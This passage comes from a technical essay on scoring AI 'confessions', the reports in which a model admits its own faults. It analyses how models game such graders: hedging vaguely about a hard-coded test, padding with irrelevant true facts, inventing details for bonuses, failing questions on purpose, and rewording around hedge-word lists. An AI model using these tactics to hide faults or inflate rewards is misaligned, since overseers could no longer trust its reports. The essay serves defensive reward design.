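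A designer can easily lose this property by adding an asymmetric penalty by hand. Suppose a grader uses the Brier reward but deducts an extra 1 for any false statement with a stated probability above 50%. A model that is 70% sure then has an expected reward of 0.49 if it states 70% (0.79 minus an expected penalty of 0.30) and 0.75 if it states 50%. Stating 50% earns more than honesty for any belief between 50% and about 87%.

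The fix is to penalize the opposite error too. The grader could deduct 3 for a false statement above 75% and 1 for a true statement at or below 75%. By the threshold argument, the two deductions together are proper, and adding them to the Brier reward leaves it strictly proper. Ahmadian (2026) proves a related result in *Minimal Superior Penalties* for classifiers that choose among several categories. Adding a penalty for every wrong classification leaves the Brier and log scores strictly proper, provided that a fixed order decides ties.

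The weight should also not be too concentrated. As α and β grow in the same ratio, the rule approaches a single threshold and hardly distinguishes between numbers on the same side of it. In Merkle and Steyvers's example, α = 30 and β = 90, which puts the threshold near 25%. A forecaster who always states 85% would then receive nearly the same score as one who always states 50%. For a confession grader with α = 90 and β = 30, the threshold would be near 75%, so a model could state almost any low number for a fault it half suspected, with little effect on its score.

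### Different proper rules train different models

All strictly proper rules have the same best answer, but they differ in how much they deduct for being wrong by a given amount, so they can rank forecasters differently. Merkle and Steyvers ranked ten people on 21 forecasts of world events, and the rankings under the Brier and log scores had a correlation of only 0.15. With α = 9 and β = 3, which penalizes confident false claims heavily, the best forecaster was someone who ranked sixth under the Brier score.

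The choice of scoring rule also matters in training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B once with each of five strictly proper scoring rules, keeping the data and training settings the same. The model read news summaries and gave the probability of an event that had since either happened or not. The researchers used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing.

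In the table, the Brier score is the average of (*q* − *a*)², so lower is better. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies when forecasts are sorted into ten groups by stated probability. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model writes.

| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Tokens per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
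| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta, α = 2, β = 8 | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta, α = β = 8 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

The rule with α = β = 8 puts most of its weight near 50%. It produced the worst calibration of the five rules, and its answers were about seven times as long as those under the spherical rule but no more accurate.

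Turtel and colleagues ran most of these conditions only once, so chance may explain the smaller differences. When they repeated the log and Brier conditions three times each, the models ranked events equally well on average and had nearly equal Brier scores. But the researchers estimated that the Brier-trained models drew more relevant information from the news, while the log-trained models had less systematic bias and less random variation. None of the five rules penalized false claims more than missed ones, so the experiment doesn't show how a rule designed to discourage false admissions would perform.

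*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and rules that do the reverse. One rule of the first kind gives *q* for a correct answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, where *q* is the stated confidence. A model that is 70% sure still does best by stating 70%, but it loses 0.13 on average by stating 90% and only 0.05 by stating 50%. In the experiments, rules of the first kind tended to produce less confident models than rules of the second.

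An asymmetric proper rule may still make a model somewhat too cautious in practice, because training never finds the exact optimum and corrects errors less when they carry the smaller penalty. The designer can measure the effect by comparing stated probabilities with how often the admissions prove true. A model that states 60% for admissions that are true 80% of the time is understating its confidence, and that understatement is much easier to detect than an unjustified "may have".

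Some common training settings can also distort a proper scoring rule. Many algorithms compare each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, then divide the difference by the spread of those rewards. Turtel and colleagues left out this division because it makes the strength of the training signal depend on which forecasts are in the group. They also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model because it would have traded off forecast quality against similarity to that model.

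### Why an honest number can accompany a vague statement

A proper scoring rule governs the probability a model attaches to a statement, but not which statement the model makes. When the model reports its honest probability *p*, the expected Brier reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest for statements that are almost certainly true or false.

Suppose the postage agent has lost part of its record and is 70% sure that "line 14 returns 41.50 whenever the weight is 12" is correct. It could instead write "something may have fallen short", which it is 98% sure the grader would count as true. If it states its confidence honestly in both cases, the specific admission earns 0.79 on average and the vague one 0.98, so the agent still does better by being vague.

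Adding a reward for being right widens the gap. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give 1 for a correct answer and subtract the Brier penalty:

*a* − (*q* − *a*)².

At the honest number, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p*².

| Statement | Belief | Brier reward | Correctness minus Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Line 14 returns 41.50 whenever the weight is 12" | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
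| "Something may have fallen short" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| "I deleted the test file" | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

As the last row shows, a model can earn full marks under the Brier reward alone by making an absurd claim and giving it a probability of zero. The correctness term removes the reward for such a claim, but it also more than doubles the advantage of the vague admission, from 0.19 to 0.47.

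Damani and colleagues prove that a model maximizes their reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct, together with an honest probability. Designers want this when a question has one right answer, but in an open-ended confession the statement most likely to be correct is the vaguest one. "Something fell short" is true whenever "line 14 is hard-coded" is true, and in many other cases as well.

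Choosing a different proper scoring rule doesn't prevent vagueness. Tan and colleagues list conditions for a reward that encourages both accuracy and honest confidence, including that the expected reward for stating honest confidence must rise with the chance of being correct. Any reward that meets this condition gives a higher expected reward to a vague statement than to a more specific, less certain one. The condition makes a model try its best on an exam question, but in an open-ended confession it makes the model choose the safest wording.

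The difference shrinks as the model becomes surer of its specific admission. At 99% confidence, the specific admission earns 0.98 under the reward with the correctness term, so a vague one can earn at most 0.02 more. The gap is therefore most harmful for faults that the model is moderately unsure about or that the grader has trouble confirming.

### What happened in question answering

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on tasks where the model could not easily choose a vaguer statement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed its uncertainty and then stated a probability.

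They compared their reward with several alternatives, on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar sets of questions.

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness plus log score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
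| 1 if correct, 0.5 for "I don't know" | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| Brier reward only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Brier reward only, applied to the analysis and probability | 62.0% | 0.08 | 52.8% | 0.25 |

The model trained only for correctness gave nearly every answer a probability above 90%. The model trained with the Brier penalty used the whole range of probabilities, which closely matched its accuracy, and it answered almost as many questions correctly. On unfamiliar questions, its calibration error was less than half that of the model trained only for correctness, but still large. The results for mathematics were similar. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an accuracy of 72.7% and a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the other model.

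The reward for "I don't know" resembles the abstention rewards in the previous section. It improved calibration compared with rewarding correctness alone, but much less than the Brier penalty did. This is probably because it teaches the model to judge whether its confidence is above a single threshold, but not how confident it is.

When trained on the Brier reward alone, the model soon learned to give empty or trivial answers with a probability of zero, even though it had started as the model trained for correctness. These answers were perfectly calibrated but useless. This is the most extreme form of the statement-choice problem. A confession grader that scored only calibration could give full marks to a list of absurd faults, each correctly assigned a probability of zero.

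Damani and colleagues prevented the collapse by applying the Brier reward only to the text of the analysis and the probability, so the training had no direct influence on the answer. Confession training could similarly use a proper scoring rule only for the confidence numbers and a different reward for the choice of statements. The proper rule would then not encourage vagueness, but the other reward would still have to favour specific statements.

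The log score caused a similar collapse in a small artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer and state a probability of zero. When the reward is correctness plus the log score, a guess with a 25% chance of being right earns −0.31 on average if the model states that chance honestly, while the invalid answer earns 0. A guess needs about a 65% chance of being right to do better. The model learned to give the invalid answer nearly every time and got nothing right, whereas the model trained with the Brier penalty was right 34.4% of the time.

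On HotpotQA, the log score did not cause this collapse. Tan and colleagues later found that models can exploit such a reward selectively on practical datasets, deliberately failing some questions so they can honestly state a low probability of being right. Rewards that met their conditions resisted this. For the Brier penalty, the condition is that the reward for being right must be at least as large as the largest possible penalty. If the reward is 1 and the largest penalty is 2, a correct answer with a stated probability of zero earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the model can gain by failing.

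*Beyond Binary Rewards* offers little evidence on whether a model would choose vaguer statements when it could, because the tasks it used already determined how specific an answer had to be. On HotpotQA, the grader accepted an answer only if it matched the reference text exactly, so "a city in France" would have earned nothing where the reference was "Lyon". The mathematics questions used for training all had numerical answers.

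The reward depended on the final answer and the stated confidence, but not on the content of the uncertainty analysis. In mathematics, Damani and colleagues found that the analyses stayed generic and often did not refer to specific steps in the solution, even as calibration improved. A model can therefore learn to state accurate confidence without learning to explain where a mistake might be.

Training the model first to imitate 500 examples from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, improved its analyses. This lowered the calibration error in mathematics from 0.10 to 0.08, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Much of that loss came from the model putting arbitrary numbers in its answers, and adding a line to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%. Training the model first on examples of specific confessions might help in the same way, but later training with a reward that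 favours vagueness could gradually undo the habit.

### Fixing the questions in advance

The grader can remove the choice of statement by asking the questions itself. For the postage task, it might ask the agent for the probability of each of these:

- The code returns a fixed value for the input of at least one test.
- The agent changed a test file.
- The function returns a wrong price for some weight that the tests do not cover.

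The sum of the Brier rewards is a proper scoring rule for the whole list, because each stated probability affects only the reward for its own question. The agent can no longer answer "some shortcuts". If it is 99% sure that it hard-coded a value, stating 99% earns 0.99 on average, stating 50% earns 0.75, and stating 5% to appear innocent earns 0.11.

A question can also be open-ended, such as "Which line contains the fixed value?" Every acceptable answer must name a line, so rewarding the answer most likely to be correct no longer favours vagueness. The reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* suits such questions, provided the grader gives no credit for vague answers such as "somewhere in the pricing function".

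If at most one of the listed possibilities can be true, the designer can check whether their stated probabilities add up to no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues found that their model's probabilities for competing answers added up to about 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded 100% on unfamiliar questions. If a model's probabilities for the possible causes of one wrong price added up to 160%, the designer would know the model was overconfident even before anyone had found the cause.

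A grader can apply the same idea to ordinary prose. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, score students' reviews of one another's homework. A language model summarizes the instructor's reviews of an assignment into a list of rubric points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. For each point, the model decides whether a student's review agrees, disagrees or gives no information. A proper scoring rule compares these judgments with the instructor's review of the same homework.

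Silence counts as stating the prior, which is the frequency of that point in the instructor's reviews. In one of the rules that Lu and colleagues describe, silence always earns 0.5. If one run in ten contains a hard-coded test, the rule gives these rewards for a confession's treatment of that point:

| Confession | Test is hard-coded | Test is not hard-coded |
|---|---|---|
| Admits it | 1.00 | 0.44 |
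| Gives no information | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Denies it | 0.00 | 0.56 |

If the language model correctly classifies "some shortcuts" as giving no information about the tests, the hedge earns 0.50 and loses its advantage. If the model instead classifies the phrase as an admission, the hedge earns as much as naming line 14. The designer should test this step with many vague phrases before training.

The table also shows a drawback, which is that an admission scores higher than silence whenever the model assigns the fault a probability above 10%, because a false admission lowers the score by only 0.06. Lu and colleagues assume that a reviewer either knows the answer or has no information beyond the prior, which fitted their data. A model that assigns the fault a probability of 30% would break this assumption, and the rule would reward it for a flat admission that is probably false. Asking for probabilities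 and scoring them with an asymmetric strictly proper rule avoids this problem.

Under the Brier reward, a model that always states 2% for a fault with a 2% base rate averages 0.98, although its answers add nothing to the base rate. Meteorologists know this problem from rain forecasts. The rule in the table avoids it by being equitable, meaning that anyone who gives the same answer every time averages 0.5, whatever that answer is. This also makes scores easy to interpret.

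*On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) shows that a broad class of equitable scores is proper but not strictly proper. Forecasts on the same side of the base rate can earn the same expected score even if they differ greatly. Given the same beliefs, one such score favours a wetter forecast in a dry climate than in a wet one. If used to score confessions, it would similarly encourage admitting to rare faults on slight suspicion.

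How the grader combines the points also matters. Lu and colleagues average the scores for all points with fixed weights. Another proper rule scores only one point, which the reviewer chooses. That rule would let the postage agent choose the point about changing test files, which it knows it did not do, and avoid being scored on the hard-coded value. Averaging is safer for confessions because the model cannot choose which points count.

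Lu and colleagues fitted the weights to match human instructors' scores as closely as possible while keeping the rule proper. They argue against simply asking a language model to rate a text, because such ratings are not guaranteed to reward honesty, and earlier work found that invented comments may score higher. Their experiments scored existing student reviews, so they do not show how a model would adapt to the rule in training.

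Fixed questions cannot reveal faults that nobody thought to ask about. Questions about hard-coded values and altered tests, for example, would not reveal that an agent had copied its rates from an outdated file. The guarantee of honesty doesn't depend on how good the questions are, so a model could answer all of them honestly while the worst fault stayed hidden.

A final question such as "Did anything else go wrong?" reduces this problem, but only if the grader has the correct answer. If the grader marks "no" as correct whenever it finds nothing, it rewards the model for hiding faults that are hard to find. The list also works only for faults that somebody can confirm or rule out, such as the planted faults discussed earlier.

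### Scoring against a prior

Instead of fixing the statements, the grader can pay according to how surprising they are. Let *r* be the prior, meaning the probability that a well-informed reader would give the statement before seeing the confession. The grader takes the log score for the model's number and subtracts the log score that the prior would have earned:

- **true:** ln(*q*/*r*)
- **false:** ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*))

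The model cannot change the prior of a given statement by changing its number, so the rule stays strictly proper. But the prior differs between statements, and this changes which one is worth making. At the honest number, the expected score is

*p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)).

This measures, in nats, how much the model's belief adds to what the reader already knew. It is zero when the belief equals the prior and positive otherwise.

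| Statement | Prior | Belief | Expected score in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Line 14 returns 41.50 whenever the weight is 12" | 0.01 | 0.70 | 2.62 |
| "Something may have fallen short" | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| "I deleted the test file" | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| "The file has 212 lines" | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.50 |

The specific admission now earns about 50 times as much as the vague one, although the model is much less sure of it. The absurd claim with a probability of zero, which earned the maximum Brier reward, earns almost nothing. Even a model only 6% sure about line 14 would do slightly better by stating that suspicion with 6% confidence than by making the vague admission.

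The prior could come from how often auditors have found each fault in similar runs, or from a second model that is given the task but not the code. The prior need not be very accurate to remove the advantage of hedging. If the prior for line 14 were 0.10 instead of 0.01, the specific admission would still earn 1.03 nats. However, the second model must not be given the evidence that the confession is meant to reveal. If it is given the code and assigns a 60% probability to the hard-coded line, an honest admission at 70% earns only 0.02 nats.

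The weakness of this method is that the log score measures how improbable a true statement was but not whether it matters to the reader. In the last row of the table, stating the length of the file earns more than the admission about line 14, because the length is hard to guess and easy to check. But the length has nothing to do with whether the agent followed its instructions.

The grader could score only statements that explain why the model failed an objective. This would exclude statements about the length of the file, but the grader would have to judge relevance, and a model might learn to make trivial details sound like faults. Lu and colleagues give more weight to important rubric points, but this works only for faults already in the rubric. An honest statement never has a negative expected score against an accurate prior, so the model can raise its total by adding every surprising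 detail that the grader will accept as relevant.

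## How to pay for specific detail without buying invention

Scoring against a prior rewards any surprising fact, including the length of a file. A designer has more control by choosing which details count and adding a fixed reward, the specificity bonus, for each one the grader marks correct. If the bonus is too small, the model still does best by leaving out anything it is slightly unsure of, but if it is too large, the model gains by guessing.

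### Setting the size of the bonus

By the earlier formula for single details, stating a detail raises the expected reward when its chance of being correct is above *c*/(*c* + *b*), where *c* is the penalty for a wrong detail and *b* is the bonus for a correct one. This assumes omissions are not penalized. The table uses *c* = 3.

| Bonus | Break-even | Average reward for a detail that is 90% likely | Average reward for a detail that is 40% likely |
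|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 7.8 | 1.8 |

With a bonus of 9, the model gains by stating details that it thinks are probably false, and it can gain even when its guesses contradict one another. If the postage agent knows that the hard-coded value is on line 14, 31 or 52 but not which, it can claim all three, gaining 9 points for the right one and losing 6 in total for the other two. With a bonus of 3, it would lose 3 points overall. The grader can also prevent this by scoring only one answer to each question.

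The designer gets a break-even of *t* by setting the bonus *b* to *c*(1 − *t*)/*t*. If the grader also penalizes omissions, the bonus can be smaller by (*d* − *f*)*m*, the amount a complete confession already saves.

The right break-even depends on what details are worth to the reader. In the notation used earlier for code review, a true detail saves the reader *S*, checking any detail takes effort *V*, and a false one does further damage *F*. A bonus of *S* − *V* and a penalty of *V* + *F* then give the reader's threshold, (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*). With *S* = 10, *V* = 1 and *F* = 2, the bonus is 9 and the penalty is 3, so the reader would want to hear about anything at least 25% likely. But a flat statement is a poor way to report something that is probably false, so the break-even for flat statements should stay at 0.5 or above. The model can report weaker suspicions as probabilities under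 a proper scoring rule.

The grader's mistakes set two further limits on the bonus. Let *a* and *e* again be the shares of true and false details that the grader accepts. The bonus must be above *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*, or the model will leave out even details it is certain of. It must be below *c*(1 − *e*)/*e*, or making details up will raise the model's average reward. If the grader accepts 30% of false details and the penalty is 3, the upper limit is 7. With a bonus of 9, each invented detail would earn 0.6 on average.

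The lower limit on the bonus can matter too. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) audited VeriScore, a program that splits a text into claims and checks each one against web search results. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If such a program accepted half of all claims, it would accept about 73% of the true ones and 4% of the false ones. With a penalty of 3, a bonus of 1 would be slightly too small to make any detail worth stating.

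### How specific an answer the bonus produces

People face a similar choice when they answer from memory. Someone asked when a shop opened can say "1994" or "some time in the 1990s", and the second answer is safer but less useful. Psychologists call this the accuracy–informativeness trade-off. For a model in training, the bonus and the penalty determine how specific to be.

Suppose the postage agent has lost part of its record. It is 95% sure it hard-coded a test, 80% sure it was test 5, and 30% sure the value is on line 14. The penalty is 3, and the grader scores each detail separately.

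| Bonus | Break-even | Most specific statement that pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | "I hard-coded a test" |
| 1 | 0.75 | "I hard-coded test 5" |
| 3 | 0.50 | "I hard-coded test 5" |
| 9 | 0.25 | "I hard-coded test 5 on line 14" |

Bonuses of 1 and 3 produce the same confession, so the designer does not need an exact value. The break-even accuracy only has to be below the model's accuracy on the details it mostly gets right and above its accuracy on those it mostly gets wrong. The designer can estimate both accuracies from runs with known faults.

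The result changes if the grader rejects a whole sentence because one detail in it is wrong. Suppose the bonus is 3 and the agent is 55% sure of the line number. With separate scoring, adding the line number raises the expected reward. With all-or-nothing scoring, the sentence about test 5 earns 4.2 on average without the line number and 3.6 with it, because a wrong line number would also lose the credit for the test. A grader meant to reward detail should therefore split sentences into separate claims before scoring them.

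### Bonuses for detail in factuality training

Researchers have tried such a bonus on models that write long factual answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, with a faster version of VeriScore as part of the reward. If an answer contains *T* claims and the search results support *F* of them, the reward is

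*F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μR*.

The first term is close to the answer's precision, the share of its claims that have support. The second is the bonus for detail. *R* is meant to keep answers relevant. It is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues trained the model with different weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The table's last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

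| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

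With the relevance term in place, a bonus weight of 0.1 raised the number of supported claims from 29.0 to 44.2. It also raised the number of unsupported claims, meaning false or unconfirmed ones, from 10.8 to 17.0. That is about two additional unsupported claims for every five additional supported ones. Precision hardly changed, so someone who watched only that figure would have missed the increase in unsupported claims.

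The reward formula explains why such a small weight had this effect. Without the bonus, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being supported is above *F*/(*T* + 1), roughly the precision of the answer so far. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, that threshold is 0.73. With a natural logarithm in the bonus, a weight of 0.01 lowers it to 0.72, a weight of 0.1 to 0.65, and a weight of 1 to 0.31. The logarithm also makes the bonus for the first supported claim about 22 times as large as for the thirty-first. That suits a confession about one fault, where the first few details are usually enough to find it. If a run has several faults, the bonus should restart for each one, or describing the last will add little reward.

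Chen and colleagues added the bonus because a model can get high precision by writing very little. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses their reward as a baseline, gives the same explanation. But the table does not show this problem, since training on precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. One reason may be the 1 in the denominator, which gives an answer with one correct claim a score of only 0.5 and an answer with 50 correct claims a score of 0.98. Their main reported model also had a detail weight of zero. So although the experiment is good evidence about what a bonus does, it is weak evidence that their model needed one.

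#### True but irrelevant claims

The model in the third row of the table has the highest precision and far more supported claims than the untrained model, yet GPT-4o preferred its answers least. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

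A confession could do the same. The postage agent might correctly describe the function's arguments, the order of the tests and the format of the rate table without mentioning line 14.

Amatya and colleagues examined this weakness while trying to reproduce the method. They did not recover the published gains, but this does not refute those gains, because they used about a tenth of the original training and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Precision rose slightly, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per biography. They also found that the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer, and that 36% of the model's biographies contained at least one such claim.

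This shows that padding can raise the reward, but not that training with the reward caused any padding. Among the models that wrote answers of normal length, including those that Amatya and colleagues trained with quite different rewards, 36% to 46% of biographies contained irrelevant claims. The model trained with this reward was at the bottom of that range.

In the original experiment, the relevance term raised the preference rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. However, it judges the answer as a whole, so one irrelevant claim among thirty will rarely change its verdict. A grader could judge the relevance of each claim instead, but it would make mistakes. The language model that Amatya and colleagues used for this was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. A confession grader should give an apparently irrelevant detail no bonus rather than a penalty, because nearly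 half of the details it dismisses may be useful.

### Paying for a checklist

Another way to discourage padding is to reward answers to particular questions instead of the number of details. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *From Refuse to Richness*. For each of their 4,000 training prompts, two language models listed the points that a good answer should cover, and a third merged the lists. Required points were worth up to 80% of the checklist score. Optional points were worth the rest, but counted only if the answer covered all the required ones.

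The support score was 1 if every factual sentence in the answer had support and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained models on this score alone, on the checklist alone, and on combinations. One combination added a relevance term like the one Chen and colleagues used and a bonus of 0.1 log(1 + *F*), where *F* is now the number of supported sentences.

The following results are for Qwen3-4B answering questions about a supplied document, the part of the evaluation most like grading a confession against a file. Each figure is an average across two judge models.

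| Reward | Answers with full support | Checklist covered | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 44% | 60% | 9.5 |
| Support only | 81% | 43% | 4.6 |
| Support, bonus for detail, relevance | 71% | 55% | 8.9 |
| Support and checklist | 61% | 72% | 13.8 |
| Support, checklist, relevance | 58% | 75% | 15.4 |
| Checklist only | 25% | 85% | 28.4 |

Training on support alone produced the sparse answers that Chen and colleagues worried about. The model wrote half as many factual sentences and covered less of what the question needed. In early runs with a second model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, answers became so short within a few steps that the researchers penalized very short ones.

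The general bonus brought the number of factual sentences almost back to its original level, but coverage stayed below that of the untrained model. The checklist raised coverage well above that level but lowered support somewhat. With the DeepSeek model, combining the support and checklist rewards raised full support from 37% to 78% and coverage from 62% to 73%. Rewarding the right details can therefore raise coverage more than rewarding any detail, and it need not make the answers less reliable.

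Rewarding checklist coverage alone was a mistake, because nothing discouraged unsupported claims. The combined reward has a milder form of the same problem. An answer loses the support score at its first unsupported sentence, so later ones bring no further penalty and may happen to cover more points on the checklist. A confession grader can avoid this by penalizing each false detail separately.

For planted faults, the designer can write the checklist in advance. For unknown faults, the grader can use the same five questions each time:

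- What did the model do?
- Where is it?
- Which cases does it affect?
- What is the consequence for the user?
- Which objective did it fail?

The postage agent can answer all of these questions in a few sentences, from the fixed value on line 14 to the wrong prices for other parcels above 10 kilograms. Answering a question earns one bonus per fault, so stating that the file has 212 lines earns nothing. Confessing to "some shortcuts" answers none of the questions properly. The grader should also merge descriptions of the same fault, or the model can collect the bonuses twice by describing line 14 as both a hard-coded test and a pricing error.

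A model may not know all five answers, and the checklist should not push it to guess. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with the same problem by basing its checklist of facts on what the model could already state correctly before training. A confession grader could similarly accept "unknown" without penalty when the model's record does not contain the answer.

### A bonus for the gravest admission

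Rewarding each detail does not make the model describe its most serious fault. An agent that tampered with a measurement could earn the full bonus by describing a badly named variable in perfect detail. The reader who raised the tampering objection to Barak and colleagues suggested a large bonus that depends on the severity of the worst fault accurately confessed.

If a grader rewards completeness and notices nothing wrong, a confession that lists only minor issues already looks complete and gets full marks, so admitting the tampering cannot raise its score. The proposed bonus makes a higher score possible for that admission. It also removes the incentive to pad, because ten trivial admissions earn no more than the worst of them.

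The bonus must make up for the chance that the grader fails to understand the explanation. Let *u* be the chance that it understands and accepts the admission, *c* the penalty if it doesn't, and *G* the extra bonus for a grave fault over a minor one. If the grader hardly ever discovers the tampering by itself, admitting it pays when

*G* > *c*(1 − *u*)/*u*.

*G* only has to be about a twentieth of the penalty at the 95% chance in the reader's original example, but it has to be four times the penalty at 20%. The reader thought 20% was about the lowest chance at which the idea would work, and that this would cover most flagrant cheating but perhaps not deliberate underperformance on tasks where quality is hard to judge.

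With a bonus of that size, the model also gains by inventing grave faults if the grader accepts more than one in five false confessions to them. The proposal therefore suits faults that are hard to explain and hard to fake, such as tampering that the grader can reproduce once it knows where to look.

The reader did not test the idea, which would need three precautions. The grader has to judge seriousness by the act, not the wording, or the model will call line 14 a "falsification of the test results". The grader also has to demand specifics, because "I may have compromised the validity of the results" sounds serious and is nearly impossible to refute. Finally, the bonus must reinforce only the confession. If it also reinforces the main answer, the model gets more reward for cheating badly and admitting it than for doing the work properly. The designer can prevent this by comparing several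 confessions about the same run, so that a worse run gives no advantage.

### A deduction for hedging

A grader can penalize doubtful wording instead of rewarding detail. *ClaimDiff-RL* does this with a list of phrases that includes expressions of doubt ("possibly", "might be"), approximations ("roughly"), alternatives ("red or orange"), and phrases like "hard to tell". A caption may contain one of these for every 90 words without penalty. For each one beyond that, the grader multiplies the reward by exp(−0.1), or about 0.905.

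In a 180-word text with seven hedges, two carry no penalty and the other five reduce the reward to exp(−0.5), or 61%, of its base value. A base reward of 0.9 falls to 0.55.

The researchers trained their captioning model with and without this deduction, using the middle set of weights described earlier. The captions contained 1.75 listed phrases per 100 words without the deduction and 0.89 with it. The free allowance works out to 1.11 per 100 words, so the model seems to have learned to stay just within it.

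The deduction did not greatly increase errors, as it could have if the model had started asserting things it previously hedged. On the 160 test images, false claims fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. On 3,000 other images, however, the excess of errors over Gemini's captions rose from 0.52 to 0.68. With one training run per condition, none of these differences is large enough to rely on. The researchers also chose the factor of 0.1 without tuning it.

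The deduction would be less effective against the hedged confession in the postage example. "The solution may rely on some shortcuts in its handling of certain cases" contains only one listed phrase, "may", so a hedge worth 0.6 would still earn 0.54. With a penalty of 3 and an 85% chance of acceptance, naming line 14 earns 0.40 on average, so the hedge remains the better choice. "I took some shortcuts with the tests" contains no listed phrase, so the deduction would not reduce its reward.

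Multiplication causes a further problem when rewards can be negative, which they cannot be in *ClaimDiff-RL*. If a grader gives −3 for a rejected admission, five excess hedges would raise the reward to −1.82, so the model would gain by hedging exactly when it expects the grader to reject what it says. A designer can avoid this by subtracting a fixed amount for each excess hedge, or by shifting all rewards above zero before multiplying.

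The neutral reward that *ClaimDiff-RL* gives when the judge finds no differences also needs adjusting, because it still rewards saying nothing. Suppose a confession grader gives 1 for an accepted admission, −3 for a rejected one and 0.5 when it finds nothing to check. By the earlier formula for whole admissions, the break-even probability of acceptance is 0.875. It falls to 0.75 if the neutral reward is 0, and to 0.5 if the neutral reward is −1. The lower reward should not apply to a plain statement of compliance, because the grader can check it.

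### Signs that the model is exploiting the reward

A rising reward cannot distinguish better confessions from the following four failures, so the designer needs separate measurements for each.

Padding increases the number of accepted details without making confessions more useful. To detect it, a second model can try to find the planted fault using each confession. If the number of correct details doubles during training but the second model finds the fault no more often, the new details are probably trivia. In that case, giving the bonus only for answers to the five questions should help more than making it smaller.

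To track invented detail, the designer should count the false details per confession as well as their share of all details. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the share hardly changed while the count rose by more than half. Runs without any fault are a useful check because any specific fault the model describes in them is false. If the count rises on those runs, either the bonus is too large or the grader accepts too many false details.

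A list of phrases will always miss some hedges, and *ClaimDiff-RL* names this as a remaining risk. After training against the list, a model might write "in certain cases" or "not fully rigorous" instead of "possibly", or describe line 14 as a "compatibility value", which expresses no doubt. The warning sign is a fall in listed phrases without a rise in the number of confessions that say where the fault is. A new list would restart the same process, whereas a bonus for answering "where is it?" does not reward evasive wording.

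The last failure is that the scoring can penalize honest uncertainty, through either the deduction or a large bonus. Suppose a model is 50% sure it hard-coded a test, and the grader gives 1 for an accepted admission, 0 for a rejected one and 0.6 for a hedge. A flat admission earns 0.5 on average. The honest, hedged answer starts at 0.6, but the deduction for two excess hedges lowers it to 0.49, so the model scores higher by leaving out its doubts. A crude list of hedge words also penalizes sentences that express no doubt, such as "The value 41.50 appears on line 14", because "appears" is on the list.

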